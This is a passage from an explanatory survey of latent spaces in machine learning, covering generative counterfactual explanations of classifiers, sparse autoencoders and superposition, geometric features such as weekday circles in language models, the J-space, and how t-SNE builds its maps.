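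Both coordinates describe style, and every decoded image is still a 1. The change therefore shows that the classifier's decision depends on how the digit was written. That is a fault in a classifier meant to identify digits, though it would not be in one meant to identify writers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this use of counterfactuals, noting that if the altered feature does not cause the true label, the model may have learned a shortcut from a coincidence in its training data.

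The shortest move to the classifier's decision boundary changes both thickness and slant, so it does not show whether changing either one by itself would be enough. Adding 1 to the thickness reaches the boundary, as does adding 0.75 to the slant. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two approaches and recommends moving along separate axes, which gives several counterfactuals that each change one attribute.

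However, the usefulness of separate axes depends on the latent space. With the mixed dimensions *u* and *v* from the stroke example, moving along *u* alone would add about 0.43 to both thickness and slant. The smallest change also depends on how the latent space measures distance. Rotating the axes preserves distances, so the shortest move would still end at the same image, but stretching an axis would change where it ends. If we recorded slant in units half as large, the shortest move would add 0.69 to the thickness and, in the old units, only 0.23 to the slant. The classifier would be the same, but someone comparing the images would probably attribute more of the decision to thickness.

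### StylEx

Real images have many more than two properties, and often nobody knows in advance which ones a classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues at Google, 2021) presents StylEx, a method that looks for them automatically. StylEx uses the image generator StyleGAN2, which converts its latent code into a longer list of "style" numbers that control its layers. Earlier work had found that many of these numbers each change one visible property.

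A generator trained only to produce realistic images might leave out small details that a classifier uses. The Google researchers therefore gave the generator the classifier's output for the original image along with the image's code. During training, they also penalised any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and for its reconstruction. Further penalties kept the reconstruction close to the original and made it look real.

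After training, a search procedure raises and lowers each style number in a set of images and records how the classifier's output changes. It selects the number with the largest average effect, sets aside the images for which that change is sufficient, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards any number that shifts the output in the same direction whether the number is raised or lowered.

The researchers then tested how often changing at most ten of these numbers could reverse a classification. They used 1,000 images for each classifier and compared StylEx with a generator trained without the classifier.

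| Classifier | Reversed, generator trained without the classifier | Reversed, StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but was essential for retinas, because the generator trained without it produced only healthy ones. Cats and dogs look so different that ten changes to an image were rarely enough to change the classifier's decision, though forty were enough for 94% of the images.

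People could also recognise the changes. In one test, participants saw animations of two properties changing and picked the one that matched a pair of examples. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, against 50% by chance. When other participants described the property with the most influence on perceived age, all of them used the word "glasses". The system had found this influence on the classifier without being told to look for glasses. The researchers point out that the link may reflect a bias in the classifier's training rather than a real relation between glasses and age.

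### medXGAN

In medical images, the designer may want to separate disease from anatomy in advance. *medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) gives its generator two codes, *z*₁ for anatomy and *z*₂ for signs of disease. *z*₂ is zero for a healthy image and a list of random numbers for a diseased one, since a disease can appear in many ways in the same body. During training, a fixed classifier scores each generated image, and the generator receives a penalty of −log *p*(*y*), which grows as the classifier's probability for the intended label *y* falls.

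To explain the classifier's decision about a real scan, the program looks for the pair of codes whose decoded image best matches the scan, both in its pixels and in the output the classifier gives for it. It then sets *z*₂ to zero, keeps *z*₁, and decodes again. The difference between the two decoded images is the explanation. The program can also move *z*₂ towards zero in steps, to show where the classifier changes its answer.

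For brain scans, these codes contain 1,000 and 100 numbers, too many for a person to inspect one by one, as the transparency argument assumed. Instead, the person compares two pictures. The comparison does not show the smallest change that would alter the classifier's decision, because setting *z*₂ to zero removes everything the generator associates with disease.

Dravid and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers, one for brain tumours and one for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They generated 4,000 images for each. The tumour classifier gave the intended label to 99.2% of the generated scans, but it was right about only 85.2% of real ones. For the X-rays, the figures were 93.7% and 75.0%. The generator had evidently learned what the classifiers respond to. The gap also means its images are clearer cases than real scans, so they may be of little use for understanding the scans that confuse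 a classifier.

In another test, they used real scans held back from training. They replaced the pixels that medXGAN highlighted with the scan's average brightness and measured how much the classifier's probability of disease fell. The average fall was 0.97 for the brain scans and 0.91 for the X-rays, compared with 0.89 and 0.83 for Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights influential regions of an image. This is good evidence that medXGAN locates the classifier's cue. It does not test whether the classifier responds to the specific change that the generator drew there, because replacing the pixels removes everything in the region.

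The method also needs a good reconstruction to start from. The generator missed many details in scans that were unusually zoomed in, and Dravid and colleagues count these as failures. A user would at least see that the reconstruction did not look like the scan.

### LeapFactual

*LeapFactual* (2025) addresses a weakness of the search, which can stall when a classifier is very confident. A small change to the code then hardly affects the classifier's output, so backpropagation gives little information about which way to change the code.

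LeapFactual replaces the search with a learned movement through the latent space of a VAE. For every class, a network learns a velocity field that carries codes drawn from a normal distribution to the codes of images in that class. To turn a 9 into a 7, the program follows the field for 9 backwards a short distance, which removes some of what makes the code a 9, and then follows the field for 7 forwards. After each such "leap", it decodes the new code into an image and runs the classifier on it, and it can stop once the label is 7. The program uses only the classifier's labels, so a human annotator could take the classifier's place.

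The test used handwritten digits, a classifier that is 96.6% accurate, and a VAE whose codes have 32 numbers. The Morpho-MNIST program measured how much of the handwriting's style each method preserved. The last three columns show the average relative change in each property.

| Method | Received the target label | Thickness | Length | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the VAE's latent space | 82.8% | 17.2% | 24.7% | 29.1% |
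| VAE that receives the class as an input | 94.2% | 8.6% | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | **8.1%** | **21.3%** | **20.6%** |
| LeapFactual, "reliable" version | **99.1%** | 9.0% | 27.3% | 27.8% |

When one digit becomes another, its length and width have to change somewhat, since an 8 needs a longer line than a 1, but its thickness can stay the same. LeapFactual altered thickness less than half as much as the ordinary search did. It also had the lowest error for slant, at 250%. This figure is so high because a relative error divides by the original slant, which is close to zero for an upright digit.

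These measurements compare the counterfactual with the VAE's reconstruction of the digit, not with the original digit. They show that the leaps preserved style, but not whether the VAE had already lost some of it in the reconstruction.

The "reliable" version keeps changing the image after the classifier's output has changed, so that the image becomes a more typical member of the new class. Using photographs of galaxies, the researchers trained a weak classifier on 20% of the data and a stronger one on all of it, then made counterfactuals for the weak one. The strong classifier assigned the new label to 47% of the ordinary counterfactuals and 82% of the reliable ones. Adding reliable counterfactuals to the weak classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding ordinary ones lowered it to 79.7%.

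For someone who wants to know why the weak classifier decides as it does, I would expect the ordinary counterfactuals to be more useful.

They show how little it takes to change the weak classifier's label, even when the galaxy does not really look like the new type. The reliable ones show what the new type looks like, including features that the weak classifier did not need.

### The second model

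All these explanations use a generator trained either separately from the classifier or alongside it. Altmeyer and colleagues object that this relies on a second model to learn what realistic data look like, and argue that the resulting images may be plausible to people without describing what the classifier has learned. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise warns that an outside encoder can introduce a bias that does not match the classifier.

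One danger is that the generator cannot draw the classifier's cue. Suppose a scanner sometimes leaves a mark of strength *m* in the corner of the image, and the score in the worked example is really

$$s = 3z_1 + 4z_2 + 20m - 10.$$

The original image has no mark, and the decoder has no dimension for one. The search still ends at (1.36, 1.48) and reports thickness and slant. The classifier does depend on both, but a mark of strength 0.15 would also have changed the label without any change to the stroke, and the explanation omits this. If the score depended only on the mark, the search would find no counterfactual, as happened with the retinas, and the user would know that something was missing. The partial failure is worse because the user gets a plausible explanation with no sign that it is incomplete.

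The other danger is that the generator changes the classifier's cue together with another feature. InfoGAN-B's code for thickness also made digits taller. If a classifier used only height, changing that code could still reverse its decision, and a person comparing the images before and after the change might well name thickness as the reason.

*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that counterfactuals contain a lot of this surplus. Its system works on the pixels, gradually transforming an image into one of another class, and 99.6% of its MNIST counterfactuals received the target label. In most of the paper's examples, the classifier switched to the new label early on, and the rest of the transformation only made the new digit more convincing. Much of the visible difference between the first and last images was therefore unnecessary for the switch.

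It is harder to say how much the second model distorts explanations in practice. Altmeyer and colleagues tried to measure this by generating images from the classifier itself. They started with random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them, with some added noise, to raise the classifier's score for the target label. The more a counterfactual differed from these images, the less faithful they considered it. For a simple MNIST classifier, the unfaithfulness scores (lower is better) were 0.248 for the latent search, 0.247 for the pixel search and 0.243 for their own method, which uses no generator. For a convolutional classifier, the scores were 0.248, 0.249 and 0.248, in the same order.

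On this evidence, searching a latent space barely reduces faithfulness. But the scores are so close that the measure may not distinguish such images well. Altmeyer and colleagues also restricted their method to the leading PCA components, which raised its score for the simple classifier from 0.243 to 0.246. They suggest that this classifier was sensitive to variation that the components leave out. This is the problem of the missing cue, though the effect here was small.

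Their method's independence makes its digits less realistic. On a measure of implausibility, it scored 0.420 for the simple classifier, compared with 0.301 for the latent search. There is disagreement about what an explanation is for. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) argues that an example is useful only if it comes from a "possible world", which rules out invisible noise. But if invisible noise changes a classifier's answer, that is a fact about the classifier, and a decoder that cannot produce the noise will not reveal that fact.

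### Training with the classifier and testing on real images

One response is to train the generator with the classifier, as StylEx and medXGAN do. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from the retinal images, where it raised the share of reversed decisions from none to all. It makes the latent space less likely to lack a cue the classifier uses, but it does not separate that cue from properties that occur with it. The penalty in StylEx only requires the classifier to give the same output for a reconstruction as for the original, so a mixture of properties can satisfy it. The approach also requires training a new generator for each new classifier.

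*GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time series such as sensor readings, notes that a more powerful generator can raise an explanation's measured faithfulness while making the measurement less meaningful. The paper therefore tested the generator directly, by checking whether new observations fell within its predicted ranges as often as they should. The predictions were poorly calibrated for the kinds of data where the explanations had scored best.

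At the opposite extreme, *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves the classifier out. The method learns which factors distinguish two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and swaps only those factors. The resulting images show how the two groups differ, unaffected by the classifier's biases, but they cannot reveal those biases or explain how a particular classifier tells the groups apart.

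The other reply is to check the explanation on real images. The first step is to check that the classifier classifies an image and its reconstruction the same way, since otherwise the explanation starts from a different decision. LeapFactual takes its starting label from the reconstruction, so a user would have to make this comparison separately. The comparison matters more for complicated images. Sevellec and colleagues did not run LeapFactual on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, because reconstruction errors would have dominated the results.

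The next step is to make the proposed change without the generator. If StylEx suggests that glasses affect perceived age, one can photograph people with and without glasses and run the classifier on both sets of pictures. If its output stays the same, the generator must have changed something else along with the glasses. For digits, a program can thicken the strokes of a real image without changing its height, and the output of the classifier that uses only height would stay the same. This test can confirm a cue that the generator found, but it does not help to find one that the generator never drew. It is also hard to do where explanations matter most, because nobody can X-ray the same lungs on the same day both with and without the disease. Masking part of a real scan, as Dravid and colleagues did, is often the closest available substitute.

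## Is the inside of a large language model a low-dimensional latent space?

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers, and nobody has found a way to reduce these lists as a whole to a few coordinates that a person could inspect. Some quantities, such as the day of the week or the length of a line of text, each take up only a few dimensions. Researchers often find these quantities by first expanding the representation into more dimensions.

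A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The last step multiplies the final list by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent space" for the hidden states between the input tokens and these scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, a freely available model of modest size, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

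Unlike a VAE, a language model has no decoder to show us what each dimension of its middle layers does. Changing the value of one of the 4,096 dimensions slightly alters the scores of more than 100,000 possible next tokens, and the effect may differ in another sentence.

The coordinates can also be arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the vectors a model uses to represent words. If we multiplied them all by a random invertible matrix and built the inverse into the weights that follow, the model would behave exactly as before, but its coordinates would be completely different. Linear autoencoders have the same freedom in the choice of the matrix *Q*.

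### More features than dimensions

Since single coordinates often mean little, researchers look for meaningful directions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, and Elhage and colleagues generally treat each feature as a direction. If the features have values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and directions *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on, the activations are

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

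In the best-known example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more features than that, by allowing the directions to overlap. Suppose a network has to store three features in two dimensions. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

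$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To read a feature's value, the network takes the inner product of *h* with that feature's direction. The inner product of any two of these directions is −0.5, which measures how much they interfere. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A rectifier then sets the two negative readings to zero, which makes all three correct.

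Interference causes errors when several features are active together. If the first two both equal 1, then *h* is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true value. If all three equal 1, the directions cancel and *h* is zero.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 0.7% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this rises to 50%. Superposition therefore works better for rare features, and many properties of text are rare. For example, few sentences mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

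The rectifier is essential because, without it, even the best triangle of directions is no better than storing two features perfectly and ignoring the third. With one feature active at a time, both approaches have an average squared error of ⅓.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this kind on artificial data with known features. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important if the features were usually active, much as PCA would. With rarely active features, it stored more of them by letting them overlap. Five equally important features that were each active 5% of the time formed a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also measured what share of a dimension each feature gets:

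$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where *Ŵ*ᵢ is the direction *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. In the triangle, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = ⅔, so the three features together use exactly two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these findings extend to real networks.

If large models do store features this way, their individual coordinates will be hard to interpret, because each one can respond to several features. In the triangle, the first coordinate is 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is. PCA cannot separate the three features either, because it can return at most two components from two coordinates.

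### Autoencoders that lengthen the code

Separating the three features takes a code with three numbers, one more than the activations have. A sparse autoencoder produces such a code. It has one layer of encoder weights *E* and one layer of decoder weights *D*, and its code can be many times longer than its input. In the form that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give, training minimises

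$$\sum_x \Bigl[\lVert x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\rVert_0\Bigr],$$

where *x* is a list of activations and ReLU is the rectifier. The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second counts the numbers in the code that are not zero and charges *λ* for each. A count jumps from one whole number to the next, so in practice researchers replace it with a smoother penalty that backpropagation can handle.

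An ordinary autoencoder's narrow middle layer limits how many numbers its code contains, while a sparse autoencoder limits how many numbers in its code are nonzero for any one input. In the triangle example, a sparse autoencoder can turn the activations (1, 0) into the code (1, 0, 0), where each number stands for one feature.

The penalty can also make the sparse autoencoder learn the wrong features. When the first two features are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), which points in a different direction from either feature alone. If the autoencoder has a fourth unit, it can use that unit for this direction and reconstruct the activations with one active unit instead of two, which reduces the penalty by *λ*. If the first feature represented French text and the second represented recipes, the fourth unit would represent French recipes. Its activity would be easy to explain, but the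 network has no separate feature for French recipes.

These codes can be very long. In 2023, a team at Anthropic rewrote the activations of 512 neurons in a tiny language model as codes of up to 131,072 numbers. The next year, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Nobody could inspect that many features one by one, but only a few are active for any one token, and Ross and colleagues allowed an exception for large latent spaces where this is true.

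### Testing the method on known concepts

People usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. This shows what the feature responds to, but not what the model does with it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) tested both, using concepts chosen in advance. They used a formal grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (three values) and subject area (four values). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and also tried some that other researchers had trained on ordinary text.

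Most features responded to only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features, and predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten of them. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labeled activations, matched the concepts much more closely than single features from the sparse autoencoders, except when two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend label-based methods whenever the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

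One variant, which resembles the method that uses pairs of strokes with the same slant, trains on the difference between the activations for two inputs. Under suitable assumptions, its features are provably identifiable. It scored among the best of the methods that don't use labels, and its scores did not drop much even when two concepts always occurred together in the training data.

The second test was steering, or changing a feature's value and observing how the model's output changes. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most strongly correlated with it and set that feature to five times its maximum in the training data. They used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended target by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts.

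For standard sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, the average selectivity was 0.25, so the side effects added up to roughly four times the intended effect. This total covers many values. For sentiment, there are eight (two voices, two tenses and four subject areas), so a side effect would on average be about half the size of the intended one. Other types of sparse autoencoder scored higher, up to 0.84 on Pythia-70M, and some individual features were fairly selective.

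When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate results, so interactions between features do not explain the side effects. A feature can respond to just one concept in the input, and its effects can simply add to those of other features, yet it can still change several concepts in the output.

One reply is that the researchers steered the wrong features. Mueller and colleagues cite *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*, a 2025 paper that found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. If this is right, steering can still work, but the usual practice of naming features by the inputs that activate them is less reliable, since such a name may not describe what a feature does to the output.

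Mueller and colleagues also cite 2025 benchmarks in which sparse autoencoders generally did worse than simpler methods that use labels. Their own test shows that features can fail to isolate a concept, but it covers only four concepts, artificial sentences and small models, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in large models. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, such as the circles that Engels and colleagues found.

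### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues asked whether some features need more than one direction. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature for location might split into latitude and longitude, which could be independent. Positions on a circle, like those on the Ferris wheel, don't split this way under any rotation.

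To find such features, the researchers grouped the decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they aligned. They then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the result. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both Mistral 7B and GPT-2, an early language model, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The circles usually lay in the plane of the second and third components. The first component corresponded to the feature's intensity, which makes the full shape more like a cone.

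A circle in the activations may play no part in the model's answers, so Engels and colleagues tested the effect of changing it. They gave the models 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got 8 right, about as many as it would get by guessing, although it also has a circle for the days of the week.

For the intervention, they took the five leading principal components of the activations at the token for the starting day. They fitted a linear map from these to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced:

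$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

If Monday has *α* = 0, it lies at (1, 0), and Tuesday lies about 51 degrees further around the circle, at (0.62, 0.78). To change Monday to Tuesday, the researchers moved the model's point to Tuesday's position and replaced everything else in the activations with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from a question about Tuesday, so two numbers were enough to convey the starting day in these questions.

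The experiment does not show how the model adds two days to Monday. Rotating the circle by two sevenths of a full turn would work, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study that found Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for such problems.

### Seven points or a continuous ring?

If the circle is a latent space like the one for strokes, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. They noted that the days otherwise form seven clusters with nothing in between.

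Gupta and colleagues tested the gaps in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, and reported mainly on Llama. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days, then moved the model's activations along the curve in equal steps at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. We would expect this if the days were seven separate states, though part of the pattern arises because the days have seven separate words.

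They then gave the model sentences with 22 different clock times on each day. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Clock times moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the day's position about as much.

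In the most direct test, the model had to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Gupta and colleagues also used early and late times to derive a direction outside the circle. Moving the activations the same distance along this direction made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but not as positions between the days on the circle.

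When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its point moved from one of them towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other, so these sentences did not fill the gaps between days either. In Llama, the circle seems to be a good map of how the days relate to each other, but a latent traversal around it passes through points that ordinary text rarely produces.

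### Counting characters on a curve

The length of a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and determine whether the next word will fit.

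Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters so far on a line along curves in a low-dimensional part of its activations. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, twist these curves to estimate how much room remains on the line. The model then represents this estimate and the length of the next word at right angles to each other, so that a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers supported this account by intervening on the activations. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count and lead the model to misjudge the room left on the line.

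*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar shape in Llama-3.1-8B. The activations, averaged for each count and projected with PCA, form something like a helix, a curve that turns as it rises. The helix needs three dimensions, even though the count alone locates every point on it. At the fifth layer, removing the three leading PCA directions, which contain the curve, sharply increased the error in line breaks at every width tested.

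One likely reason a model stores a count in three dimensions rather than along a straight line is that later layers read activations with weighted sums. Along a straight line, a weighted sum can only keep rising, keep falling or stay the same, so the counts have to lie on a curve for it to be highest at 40 and lower at both 30 and 50. With the days of the week on a circle, for example, the inner product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the rest.

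### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Sparse autoencoders use straight directions, so it is unclear how well they can represent a curve. For example, three directions at 120 degrees are enough to reconstruct any point on the weekday circle, with at most two in use at once. The code for Tuesday would be (1.07, 0.90, 0), which is hard to recognise as Tuesday. A code with seven units, one for each day, needs only one nonzero number, so the sparsity penalty favours it. This code is easy to read, but it doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

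The interpretability company Goodfire studied this choice on artificial data with known shapes, such as spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls the code with one unit per point "shattering" and the code with a few shared directions "compact capture". "Dilution" falls between them: each feature covers part of the shape and overlaps with others. Goodfire found dilution in real language models. On a curve that represents temperature, for example, one feature was active at the cold end and another at the hot end. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar pattern for character counts, where each sparse feature covers part of the curve. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that become active when an animal is in a particular location.

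Labels for single features can therefore be accurate and still miss the larger structure. To find that structure, Goodfire groups features that tend to be active together, then looks at the shape each group spans. In Llama 3.1 8B, this revealed several curves and surfaces without anyone specifying a concept in advance. Determining whether the model uses these shapes requires a separate test, like the interventions on weekdays and line breaks.

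### The J-space

Anthropic researchers took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Instead of looking for shapes in the activations, they looked for directions that dispose the model to produce particular words. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculated how a small change to the activations affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

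$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the unembedding gives one direction in the layer for each token in the vocabulary. This method is called the Jacobian lens, because a matrix of such derivatives is known as a Jacobian. It is the closest thing in this section to a decoder, because it turns activations in the middle of the network into a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

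The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. This is different from a low-dimensional subspace. If the triangle's three directions were the whole vocabulary and we allowed only one at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. These rays span the plane, but almost every point in the plane lies off them. The directions in a real model outnumber its dimensions and may also span the whole space, but each activation in the J-space uses only a few of them, as in a sparse autoencoder.

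The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the activations' variance, so PCA could easily miss it. To test whether it affects the model's answers, the researchers replaced one word's direction with another's and left the rest of the activations unchanged. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

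The method selects directions by their influence on the output, so some effect was to be expected. The researchers therefore also found each concept's direction without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about the concept. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and exchanged each part separately. In the first test below, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The exchange succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. The second test again used questions with an unstated middle step, and the exchange succeeded only if the new answer was the most likely output.

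| Test | Lens directions | Part inside the J-space | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering with an unstated step | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6% to 7% of the variance of the concept directions in the first test, and about 10% to 15% in the second. The 28% result for the remainder fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is strong evidence that a small part of the activations carries much of the information the model uses in these tasks.

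The J-space leaves out much of what a model does. While Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use a count for line breaks without representing it in the J-space, and someone using only the lens would miss the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found.

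The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a range of layers. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still interacted normally with its J-space blocked but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory about which information in the brain is available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* concludes that the result does not settle the question.

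In its basic form, the lens has directions only for concepts that a single token can express, so it may miss an idea that takes several words. The researchers consider the lens an incomplete picture of the structure they are trying to measure.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

Many language models write out readable intermediate steps before they answer. Some newer designs pass these steps on as vectors instead of turning them into words. Yu and colleagues survey this work and give efficiency as a main motive. A written solution to a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens, each requiring a full pass through the network, and many of these tokens only keep the text grammatical and coherent.

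Turning a hidden state into a token discards information too. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, one token conveys at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that is probably redundant or useless for the next step, but a model that passes on the vector does not have to reduce it to 17 bits.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors lack "direct human legibility" and that their individual dimensions do not correspond in any simple way to things people can interpret. The representation is compact because a few vectors can replace a long passage of text. This shortens the computation, but anyone checking the reasoning gets thousands of unlabelled numbers per step instead of sentences.

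## When do low-dimensional views of a model mislead?

Most latent spaces have too many dimensions to look at directly, so researchers draw two-dimensional maps of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *LatentFlow* that scatterplots are still the dominant way to show these maps, which usually come from PCA or two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP. Every such map leaves something out, and it misleads when a viewer mistakes an artifact of the method for a property of the model. Simplified copies of a network and single directions in its activations can mislead in the same way.

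### How t-SNE draws a map

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It is designed to keep points that are neighbours in the data close together on a low-dimensional map.

The program begins with the data. For each point *x*ᵢ, it gives every other point a probability of being picked as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

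The width *σ*ᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood extends. The user chooses a single perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the program adjusts every point's *σ*ᵢ to match it. As a result, *σ*ᵢ is smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones. The program then sets *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*ⱼ|ᵢ + *p*ᵢ|ⱼ)/2*n* for *n* points, so that the probabilities of all pairs add up to 1.

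Next, the program places the points on a plane, often at random, and calculates similar probabilities from their positions *y*:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

This curve falls much more slowly with distance than the data's curve. At a distance of 5, it is still 1/26 ≈ 0.04, while the data's curve is at exp(−5²/2), or about 0.000004. A plane has less room around each point than a high-dimensional space, and the slower decline lets points that are moderately far apart in the data spread out on the map.

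Finally, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$C = \sum_{i\ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Two points attract each other when *p*ᵢⱼ is larger than *q*ᵢⱼ and repel each other when it is smaller. Placing neighbours far apart adds more to *C* than placing distant points close together. If neighbours with *p* = 0.1 are placed so far apart that *q* = 0.001, the pair adds 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46 to *C*. If distant points with *p* = 0.001 are placed so close together that *q* = 0.1, the pair's own term is about −0.005. This second error raises *C* only indirectly, because the *q* values must add up to 1 and a larger *q* for one pair leaves less for the others.

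UMAP, which Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville introduced in 2018, also matches neighbourhoods, but it measures them differently. Each point is linked only to its *k* nearest neighbours, and the link to neighbour *j* has the weight

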